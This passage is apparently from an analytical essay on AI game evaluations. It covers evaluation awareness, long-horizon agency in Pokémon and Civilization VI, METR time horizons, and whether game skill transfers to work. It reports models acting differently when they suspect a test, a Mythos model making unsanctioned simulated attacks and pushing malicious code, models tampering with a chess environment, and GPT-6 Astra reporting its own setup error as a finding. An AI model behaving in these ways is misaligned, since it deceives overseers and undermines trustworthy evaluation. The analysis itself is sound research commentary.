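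Testers could narrow this range by comparing the two groups of cases, but a model can consider the possibility that it's being tested without acting on it. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in its audits and judged that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic's report says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

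This uncertainty makes signs of progress harder to interpret. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Not all newer models improved. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

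This problem is extreme in games, because the model can usually tell from the prompt that it is playing one. Nearly every observation therefore comes from a model that knows its moves have no consequences outside the game. That knowledge could make it more willing to lie, because the lie is harmless, or less willing, because it expects researchers to read the transcript. Researchers would need to know the direction of the effect to correct for it.

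### How strong the evidence is

When a model lies because its assigned role requires it, the lie is almost no evidence of a disposition to deceive, and lies told after an instruction to win at all costs are only slightly better evidence. Harm scores and nuclear strikes in fictional crises are weak evidence of what a model would do outside them, because the setting supplies so many reasons for the behavior. They can still help researchers find conditions that change the behavior, as the deadlines apparently did with GPT-5.2.

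LieCraft provides moderate evidence that models differ in how readily they choose to deceive, but much weaker evidence of how often any of them would deceive someone at work, because the models were playing a game for points. One result from outside games supports LieCraft's ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cooperative model in LieCraft, was also one of the two models that exploited flawed tasks least in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests. But that support comes from only one model, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, regularly went beyond its announced intentions in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

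Among the game results here, tampering with the chess environment is the strongest evidence of willingness to cheat, because a model had to go outside the game to do it. The evidence would be stronger if the prompt had told the models to play fairly. A few such cases are enough to show that a model will sometimes break rules to win. It is harder to show that a model behaves well, especially if it suspects a test. A model that played 100 independent games without cheating could still have a cheating rate of up to about 3% in that game (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a higher rate wherever it thought nobody was checking.

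## Long-horizon agency

The agent that bombed Toulouse in Civilization VI could have seen French culture spreading, but noticed the threat too late to stop it peacefully. Its failure to notice in time is better evidence about its long-horizon agency than the bombing is about its willingness to do harm.

Long-horizon agency means pursuing a goal over many dependent steps. An agent has to keep track of its goal while it works on smaller tasks, remember what it has learned, notice when the situation changes, and find and recover from its own mistakes. Planning is a separate skill, since a player can work out an excellent plan on turn 50 and forget it by turn 60.

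A task can be long and still require very little long-horizon agency. A model that answers a thousand trivia questions takes a thousand steps, but question 700 doesn't depend on question 12, and a wrong answer lowers the score by one point.

The models' poor scores on TextAtari, a 2025 benchmark that describes Atari games in words, are weak evidence about how well they act over long horizons. Li and colleagues built it for runs of up to 100,000 steps, a length that only four of the 163 earlier benchmarks they surveyed had reached. To save money, they stopped the actual runs at 1,000 steps, which is a little over three minutes of play at about five steps per second. The simplest of their three agents also kept no memory from one step to the next, and three minutes of Breakout without memory is mostly a test of reactions.

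### Reliability and recovery

Suppose that any mistake ends the attempt and that mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each step right with probability p then completes n steps with probability

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 steps. An agent that succeeds 99.99% of the time has about a 90% chance. A ten-step test would hardly separate the two, because they would pass it 99.0% and 99.9% of the time.

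Few tasks are this strict. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do lasting damage, the formula becomes

chance of success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that gets one step in a hundred wrong and repairs none of its mistakes has a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps. Repairing 90% of its mistakes raises that chance to 37%, and repairing 99% raises it to 90%. An agent that makes many mistakes but repairs nearly all of them can therefore be as reliable as one that makes very few and repairs none, although it will take longer.

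Assuming that mistakes are independent overestimates the reliability of an agent that works from its own notes, because a mistake in the notes can keep affecting later decisions. qingze.bearblog.dev's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a small model that wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes while playing Pokémon. The original mistake was minor, but the model relied on the note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until its tester gave up.

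### Pokémon

Pokémon is the best-known game for testing long-horizon agency. In Pokémon Red and Blue, and in the remake FireRed, the player travels through towns and caves, trains a team of creatures, collects eight badges and then beats a final series of opponents. This takes a person about 25 hours. A player who loses a battle returns to the last place they healed, so hardly any mistake ends the game. An agent with unlimited time therefore fails mainly by getting stuck.

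| Model | Date | Help from the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Text from the game's memory, navigation tool | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | Map, helpers for finding paths and solving puzzles | Finished Blue |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | Less than Gemini had | Stuck in the last cave of Red for months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | Similar, plus zoom and saved screenshots | Finished Red |
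| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Screenshots only | Finished FireRed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Screenshots only | Finished FireRed |

Gemini finished Pokemon a year before Claude but had more help from its harness, so *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* considers Claude's run the better test of a model. Gemini has since finished the game with progressively weaker harnesses.

The failures along the way are more informative than the finishing dates. According to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, an early Claude deleted all its notes on a cave because it wrongly believed it had got through. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), by people who followed the livestream, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building, after taking 29,000 for its whole run up to that point. It needed a key lying on the floor, but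 it was convinced that items on the floor were worthless. The few times it saw the key, it often mistook it for an irrelevant character. It eventually picked the key up for no apparent reason.

Opus 4.6 reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps but then couldn't find the switches it had to push boulders onto. The post attributes this to poor vision. A commenter on the post disagrees, recalling that Opus 4.6 sometimes saw the odd-looking switch tile but dismissed it as decoration. It had once written down what a switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its memory. If the commenter is right, the failure was at least partly one of memory and reasoning.

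Opus 4.7 could see the switches and finished the game. According to the post, it was a modest improvement on Opus 4.6 that happened to remove the last obstacle. When stuck, it was quicker to try something else, which helped inside puzzles but also led it to leave caves it could have solved and have to come back later. It was also partly lucky, because it had thrown away the item that lets a player dig out of a cave. Earlier versions had used that item to escape and lost their progress.

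Step counts are a poor way to compare these runs because the developer let Opus 4.7 press more buttons per step than its predecessors, and nobody has run the older models in the newer harness.

Anthropic then announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed with much less help, using a minimal harness that supplied only screenshots, but it published no step count, cost or number of attempts. The blogger at qingze.bearblog.dev built a similar harness and ran it once, in July 2026. Each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and every 20 turns it replaced the conversation with a summary. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

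The blogger then read the model's reasoning. The instructions had told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but 141 turns before the game gave it a parcel to deliver, its reasoning already listed which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. The reasoning also correctly predicted which creature the rival would choose. Prior knowledge of the story makes it much easier to keep pursuing a goal for 25 hours.

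One badge out of eight is too little evidence for the blogger's conclusion that finishing the game at this pace is a matter of budget, because the places where earlier models got stuck for weeks all come later. The conclusion may well be true, however, since the same model did finish the game in Anthropic's run.

The newest completed run split the work between two systems. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, September 2026) reports that Jev, which is not a language model, finished the game in under a week by choosing from lists of options. Claude Opus 5 guided it when it got stuck. The win therefore doesn't show that Jev can recover from its own mistakes, because Claude supplied much of that ability.

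### SpeedrunBench: counting the cost of mistakes

Finishing a game that forgives every mistake shows persistence but not how many mistakes the player made. Those mistakes do slow the player down. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) measured how quickly models reached a goal in ten games by counting the frames each game displayed.

Three models reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue from screenshots. Claude Opus 5 was the fastest, at about 160,000 frames (44 minutes), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at about 283,000 and Grok 4.6 at about 477,000. All three would have scored the same on a test that measured only completion. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. Two lost battles account for much of Opus's delay. The record is a harsh standard, though, because its holder has practiced the route for speed, and 44 minutes would be respectable for an ordinary player.

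In another setting, the agent edits a complete list of button presses and runs it without watching the game. It then learns whether and when it reached the goal. One bad edit can ruin a run, but the agent keeps its best version and has 200 turns to improve it.

Eleven agents played SuperTux, a free game in the style of Super Mario, both with and without a working run to start from. Without one, eight agents found a route, and all eight finished in 2,405 frames or fewer. When the agents started from a slow run of 9,498 frames, none of the eleven got below 8,412. They refined a slow route when they should have replaced it, although framing the task as improving an existing run may have encouraged this. The slow run did help the three agents that never found a route themselves.

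Fujinuma and colleagues also compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar but much less famous game, to see how much models relied on what they had read. Starting from a working run, the best agent improved its time by 24.4% in Pokémon but by only 5.9% in Tuxemon. This fits the evidence of recall in Fable 5's reasoning, but the starting runs also differed. The Pokémon run contained two lost battles, and the best agent made its big gain by avoiding one of them. The Tuxemon run followed a scripted route, which may have left less to improve.

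### A simulated business

Mistakes are harder to recover from in business than in Pokémon, because the money spent on them is gone. In "Vending-Bench" (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a small daily fee, ordered stock by email and set prices. Each task is easy, but a run could last more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

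Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs. These failures typically began with a small error, such as assuming a delivery had arrived when it was still on its way. The model then based further decisions on the error and rarely recovered, so r in the formula above was low, although p was high.

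The breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's context window filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause, and a larger memory alone might not have helped. The models date from early 2025 and a single human tester is a very weak baseline, so the pattern of failure is more useful than the amounts.

### Civilization VI: a threat the agent didn't look for

Noticing change is harder in Civilization VI than in Pokémon, because several rivals are pursuing their own victories at once. There are six ways to win, and a game can last more than 300 turns. A human player sees the map, the notification banners and the movement of armies without trying to.

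The agent in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* could see the state of the game only by calling tools. Liam Wilkinson, who built the harness, gave it 76 tools for reading the game and acting in it. One returned a short text summary of its money, research and cities. Another listed its units and any enemies nearby, so if the agent didn't call that tool, it couldn't know that a hostile soldier was two tiles away. Wilkinson uses the term "sensorium effect" for the agent's unawareness of anything it doesn't think to ask about.

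In another example, the agent played India and built a powerful science program while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this was in 23 full games from April 2026, played by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 against the game's own computer opponents. The models won only three games, too few to rank them. Every model received a guide that explicitly warned it that it would know only what it asked for, and advised checking all the rivals' progress towards victory every 20 turns.

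The agents checked on their rivals every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the winning rival's threat at least 20 turns before the game ended. In eight of them, the agent never checked during those last 20 turns.

That is roughly what one would expect from an agent that checks rarely and at a steady pace:

chance of a check in the last 20 turns = 20 / number of turns between checks

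This gives 67% for an agent that checks every 30 turns and 27% for one that checks every 75. The agents actually checked in 12 of the 20 games, or 60%. They don't seem to have become more watchful near the end of the game, and the paper's records of their tool use also show no increase then.

### Was it the model or the interface?

There is a strong case for blaming the interface, which reported nothing unless the agent asked. An agent that forgot to ask received no sign that anything was wrong. A person with the same text tools and no map might also forget. Andrews and colleagues did not test human players or simple scripts on the interface, so nobody knows how much better a person would do. The Toulouse game also had software faults. When the agent finally tried to respond to France, the tools it had built for the purpose failed.

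However, the information was one call away and the model had written advice to make that call, so the interface is harder to blame. The agents showed the same weakness in following through on the intentions they recorded in their diaries. Andrews and colleagues took 142 specific commitments from the diaries, such as founding a second city, and checked whether the agents carried them out over the next ten turns. With half credit for partial completion, the models scored between 48.2% and 65.8%. One of the neglected commitments was "Check victory progress".

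Some of those commitments may have stopped making sense when circumstances changed, and the score doesn't distinguish a sensible change of plan from forgetting. But more time helped only a little. After 20 turns, the agents still hadn't started on 27.5% of those commitments.

The interface and the model were probably both at fault, since the interface hid the threat and the model didn't compensate even after a clear warning. An experiment could measure how much each contributed by having the harness print a one-line report on every rival's progress every 20 turns. The agents' main problem was attention if they then won many more games, and strategy if they kept losing. Andrews and colleagues suggest scheduled checks of this kind but haven't tried them, and they don't claim that more checking would have prevented the defeats. It might not have been enough, since in 12 of the 20 games the agent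 looked in time to see the threat and still lost.

A timer takes only a few lines of code, so these defeats are poor evidence that a well-equipped agent would overlook a slow threat. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between harnesses, so a poor result may reflect the harness rather than the model. But a timer helps only if somebody knows in advance what the agent should watch. An agent working alone in unfamiliar surroundings has to decide that for itself, and the four models of April 2026 did it badly even with a list. Those models are now several releases old, and nobody has published a comparable set of games with newer ones.

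### METR's time horizon

METR measures sustained work outside games. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and has models attempt the same ones. The tasks mostly test the skills needed for research or software engineering, as METR (2026) explains. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. In a simple form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

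Here t is the time a skilled person needs, b is how steeply the chance of success falls, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is 50%.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It had been about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

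If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 6 hours and 45 minutes, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can safely work alone for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% figure, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

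METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But people's working speeds vary considerably, and a systematic error as large as that variation would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

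Equal proportional increases in time horizon aren't equally hard for a model to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

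The long horizons also apply to work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful.

### Why hours of play don't convert

The time a person takes to finish a game may not be comparable to a METR time horizon. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which takes a person 25 hours, in May 2025. The longest horizon METR had measured by then was probably not much more than an hour. If the two figures measured the same thing, one of them would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

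The model's own playing time is a worse measure of its horizon. GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, and Fujinuma and colleagues put Gemini's time for Pokémon at over 400 hours. By that measure, Gemini would have a far longer horizon than Astra, and any model could extend its horizon by playing more slowly.

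Step counts are also a poor measure of how long a task is. Li and colleagues estimated that 100,000 steps would correspond to about a week of human work, but at five steps a second, 100,000 steps in the Atari games they used take less than six hours.

Human playing time doesn't work as a measure of long-horizon agency because much of the play is easy. The 25 hours a person spends on Pokémon include walking, reading dialogue and fighting hundreds of short battles that hardly depend on one another. The game also saves progress and allows endless retries, so an agent can advance by trying things until one works, as Opus 4.5 did with the key. By contrast, METR's tasks give credit for a finished result, and a mistake in the third hour may spoil everything after it.

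A time horizon is calculated from success rates across many tasks, whereas most Pokémon results come from a single run with no time limit. Models have also been trained on walkthroughs, so they can skip much of the work that took people 25 hours.

A proper time horizon for games would require a large set of unfamiliar games of different lengths, completion times from first-time human players, and a fixed limit on attempts. Researchers could then find the length at which a model wins half of the games. This horizon would be measured in hours of play, and only a comparison across many models could show how those hours relate to the hours of work in METR's time horizons.

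## Whether skill in games carries over to real work

Even a reliable way to convert hours of play into hours of work would not show whether the models that are best at games are also best at real work. Games differ from jobs in ways that can make a game score overstate or understate how well a model would do a job.

### Five differences between games and jobs

| | In most games | In most jobs | Effect on a game score |
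|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Closed, and the same every time | Open, with exceptions and unwritten customs | Usually overstates ability |
| Score | Given, often after every move | Missing or late, and a matter of judgment | Overstates |
| Mistakes | The player can start again | Some consequences last, but people can revise drafts | Overstates if retries are free, understates if one slip ends the game |
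| Actions | Listed, or few enough to list | Unlisted | Overstates if finding the options is the hard part, understates if the model loses its usual tools |
| Opponents | Fixed | Adversaries who adapt, or colleagues who help | Overstates for work against adversaries, understates for work with colleagues |

The most important difference is probably that real work lacks a score. No program can grade the results of the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects such as architecture and animation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that people compare each deliverable with one from a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it. A worker has to make the same judgment before handing anything in.

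*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case of poor judgment by a model. Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. In a game, the same mistake would have lost Astra points, which would have given it a reason to check its settings.

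Games with closed rules, such as chess, favor models that are good at searching through known consequences, so they can overstate how well a model would do at real work. But a model's training data includes a great deal about accounting and almost nothing about an obscure board game, so a game that testers chose for its obscurity can understate how well the model would do in an ordinary office.

Games and real work both vary in how easily mistakes can be undone. Players can recover from nearly any mistake in Pokémon, but in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but someone who sends the wrong file to a client can't undo it.

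Giving a model a short list of actions means it doesn't have to come up with them, but may also rule out its best method. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Craftax, a survival game with nine floors to explore. The models had to choose one move per turn and couldn't run scripts. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged no more than 15.8% of the maximum reward. In real work, it could have written a script to handle the repetitive parts.

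Game scores sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how well a model does real work, so nobody can estimate its performance at work by lowering its game score by a fixed amount. Researchers have also looked for a connection by comparing models' scores across many tests and by training models on games to see what else improves.

### Which other tests the games resemble

*LMGame-Bench* (Hu, Huo et al., 2025), the best-known comparison, tested 13 models on six games: Sokoban, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush, Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player looks for contradictions in testimony. Without a harness to describe the screen and store past moves, 40% of the runs by models that accept images did no better than random play. With the harness, 86.7% of runs beat random play. This matters for the comparison because scores that are mostly luck can't correlate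 reliably with other measures.

Hu and colleagues then took eight of the models and collected their scores on 20 established benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding, physics and language. They broke the resulting table into four shared factors:

score of model i on test j ≈ aᵢ₁bⱼ₁ + aᵢ₂bⱼ₂ + aᵢ₃bⱼ₃ + aᵢ₄bⱼ₄

This is the latent factor model with four hidden abilities instead of one. Each a is how much of an ability a model has, and each b is a test's loading, or weight, on that ability. Suppose a model has 0.9 of the first ability and 0.2 of the second, and a game has weights of 0.8 and 0.1 on them and zero on the other two. The predicted score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The researchers don't specify the abilities in advance. They find the values of a and b that best reproduce the table, then name each factor after the benchmarks with the largest weights on it.

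The four factors appeared to represent language and general knowledge, coding, puzzle solving, and physical reasoning. Ace Attorney was associated with language, Tetris and 2048 with puzzle solving, Candy Crush with puzzle solving and coding, and Sokoban with puzzle solving and physical reasoning. In a separate comparison, rankings on Sokoban also correlated strongly with rankings on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

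These groupings are plausible, but they are based on only eight models. If two tests correlate at 0.7 across eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.94. Even after Hu and colleagues left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied so much, there were about 100 pairs of games and benchmarks, so some would have correlated strongly by chance. Eight factors can always reproduce a table with eight rows exactly, so reproducing it approximately with four is not very impressive. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that different sets of factors can fit the same scores equally well.

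The correlation between Sokoban and mathematics scores may mostly reflect which models reasoned at length before answering. With the harness, the five models that did so all scored above zero on Sokoban, while the three that didn't (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick) all scored zero. Long reasoning also helps with mathematics and coding.

Hu and colleagues also tried to predict how models ranked in each game from five categories of benchmark. For Sokoban, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.93, with the largest weights on coding and mathematics. But the method fitted five weights and a constant to only eight models, and an ordinary regression of that size would typically reach about 0.85 on random numbers. None of the published weights is negative, so the method may have been more restricted than an ordinary regression. For 2048, they name mathematics and coding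 as the main influences, although the weight on coding is zero and the correlation is only 0.25.

The link between Ace Attorney and language has better support, because Hu and colleagues checked whether models were reciting the script. At first, the models whose output most resembled fans' transcripts also tended to score highest. The researchers then hid the names, reworded the text and required the models to reason. After that, the resemblance no longer predicted the scores, and the ranking followed judges' ratings of the models' reasoning.

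Even a precise version of this analysis would be convergent evidence at most, not predictive evidence.

### What models learn from playing

Skill in games can correlate with skill in real work because some models are better at everything. Training experiments largely avoid this problem, since they compare the same model before and after training. If practicing a game makes a model better at another task, the game and the task must have something in common.

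Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on simplified Sokoban and, separately, on Tetris with a 4 × 4 board. They then tested it on other tasks. In Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange blocks into a target order, and in WebShop, it has to find and buy a product in a simulated online store.

| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
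|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 board | 11.3% | 24.2% | 13.3% |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0% | 17.6% | 49.5% |
| Blocksworld, 2D format | 9.0% | 29.5% | 15.2% |
| Blocksworld, 1D format | 17.9% | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| Blocksworld, text format | 64.7% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| WebShop | 7.0% | 19.1% | 13.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 25.0% | 17.5% | 19.8% |

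After Sokoban training, the model's score rose by 20.5 percentage points on two-dimensional Blocksworld and by 12.1 points on WebShop. Those are large effects for practice on a single puzzle. The model did not improve at mathematics, and it got worse at database queries.

Hu and colleagues conclude that skills in planning and spatial reasoning carried over, but the three Blocksworld rows suggest that something narrower did. Before any training, the model scored 64.7% when the puzzle came as ordinary text, and Sokoban practice didn't improve that. If the three formats pose similar problems, the model could already plan the moves but couldn't read the layout, and Sokoban taught it to read layouts. That would also explain why its score rose more on two-dimensional Blocksworld than on Sokoban itself.

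WebShop has no grid, so the model's improvement there needs another explanation. The tests used the same style of prompt as the training, and WebShop, like the games, takes many turns, so the model may have learned to keep giving valid actions in the expected form, which is useful but isn't planning. Testing the trained model with a different style of prompt would help distinguish this skill from planning.

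A later experiment found that skill did carry over from a broader mix of games. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 games at once, then gave it 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning puzzles that require a direct answer. Accuracy rose from 56.04% to 63.48%. The same model reached 62.29% after training on mathematics and 58.98% after training on code.

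The improvement over the untrained model is good evidence of transfer, because it extended to algebra as well as to puzzles that resemble games. The 1.19-point lead over mathematics training is much less certain. Its 95% interval, 0.38 to 2.02 points, accounts for the choice of problems but not for chance differences between training runs, and there was only one run. The mathematics training used just 100 problems. With the same recipe of 1,024 attempts per update for 100 updates, the model would have tried each problem about a thousand times, while the games could keep producing new layouts. A larger set of mathematics problems might have eliminated the lead.

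The same game-trained model showed no clear change on competition mathematics or on SWE-bench, which uses real software repairs. The second experiment therefore supports transfer from games to puzzles but doesn't settle whether skill transfers to work. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also cite Yunfei Xie and colleagues' "Play to Generalize" (2026), in which training on visual arcade games improved results on questions about images, including mathematical ones, but those are still short questions with known answers.

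Training on real work seems to carry over to other work more easily than training on games does. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built programming tasks, and it improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. On a benchmark of software projects that take several hours, longer than anything in the training, it went from completing one of 20 tasks to five. The researchers concluded that the model had mostly learned "a way of finishing work" and not new knowledge. Games could in principle teach the same habit, but the game experiments so far used much shorter tasks and different models, so the two sets of gains aren't directly comparable.

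Transfer can also be negative, as with the database queries. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved puzzle solving but often made coding worse. Training a base model on code lowered its scores on most other subjects, partly because it began giving answers in a rigid format that the graders couldn't read. Some of the apparent losses in such studies therefore come from how answers are formatted, and some of the apparent gains may too.

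These experiments also show that a game score can become misleading once developers train on the game. Tetris practice raised the model's Tetris score by 40.5 points but its score on WebShop, a shopping task, by only 6.4. Someone who had seen the two scores rise together in other models would have expected a much larger gain on WebShop.

### Games beside science and office work

Most of these comparisons use separate tests with different time limits and harnesses. *EdgeBench*, published in July 2026 by Seed, a research group at the Chinese company ByteDance, tests games and work in the same system. It has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimization, 19 in office professions such as law and finance, 13 in formal mathematics, and eight games. Recorded estimates of the time experts spent on a task average 57.2 hours.

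Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted every task three times, for 12 hours each time. They could test their work locally and submit it to a hidden judge, which sent back a score or comments. The researchers then followed each model's best score so far and averaged it across tasks. The averages closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time the model takes to reach half that score, and β sets how steeply the score rises. With S_max = 60, t_mid = 3 hours and β = 1, a model would have 30 points after three hours, 40 after six and 48 after twelve, so its progress slows over time.

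The same formula fitted all six families of tasks, including the games. This somewhat supports Epoch AI's view that learning an unfamiliar game resembles learning a job. A model that improved steadily at science but not at all at games would have been evidence against it.

But the support is weak, because many kinds of progress follow an S-shaped curve. A best-so-far score can only rise or stay level, and averaging hides the jumps and plateaus in individual tasks. Other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.390 for this one. The families could also differ in S_max, t_mid and β, and their curves visibly differed. Even when two things follow similar curves, one may be a poor measure of the other, as height is of vocabulary in growing children.

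The design of *EdgeBench* also removed some of the differences between games and jobs. Every task came with a judge, and a bad submission did no lasting harm because only the best one counted. A lawyer can rarely send a client many versions of a contract and have only the best one count. *EdgeBench* is therefore better evidence that games resemble work that is scored and can be retried without lasting harm than that they resemble work in general. The benchmark also left out tasks whose main difficulty was seeing the screen, which makes the comparison cleaner but excludes a common weakness of models in both games and office work.

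A more direct test would compare the models' ranking on the eight games with their ranking on the other 126 tasks. With only five models, even a perfect match would leave a lot of doubt, since one model may be the best at everything.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has given models its employees' tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders checked the results against a list of requirements, and only a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

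A model that scores 65% can't necessarily do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the requirements it meets may be the easy ones, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depended on judgment. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to copy when it was asked for a chart in Epoch's style, but it crammed in too much information, while a human designer produced a simple, clear chart. One task had already been dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it.

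*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the next generation in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, yet the two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

One reason is that an index can give the same total to models with different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke the index down by subject for the previous pair of models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering but led 166 to 164 overall because of its record 170 in mathematics. Its overall lead is therefore mostly irrelevant to an employer who needs software.

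The benchmarks in an index also tend to leave out the same kind of difficulty. Hong and colleagues note that benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, so two models can tie on every such task and still differ in judgment. In the November test, models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they probably would not have found these faults by checking.

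Still, the 17-point gap may not hold for other jobs, or even for another set of tasks at Epoch. If the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would be somewhat more than twice that, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that Fable is better at this kind of work.

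Another work benchmark ranks the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first across 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, although it did badly at software engineering. Rankings on "real work", like rankings of "general intelligence" in games, therefore depend on which tasks somebody chose. A score on one company's work is evidence mainly about work like that company's.

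Epoch's test included no games, so its result doesn't show that game scores fail to predict performance at work. The 65% also isn't directly comparable with the models' high win rates at the easiest setting of Slay the Spire, because the two percentages have different pass marks. Using the win rates at the hardest setting instead would make games look harder than office work.

Comparing the two leading models on a game doesn't show whether skill in games carries over to real work either. On ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, which matches Epoch's test, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, which matches GDPx. With only two models, any game has an even chance of matching another test's ranking by luck.

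A useful study would give the same games and the same jobs to many more models, about 29 for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. It should also compare models with similar scores on a general index, as these two nearly have, because otherwise a correlation might only mean that more capable models do better at both games and work. If the model that played better in each pair also tended to do better at the jobs, the games would measure something about work that the index does not.

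## What game results can support in a risk assessment

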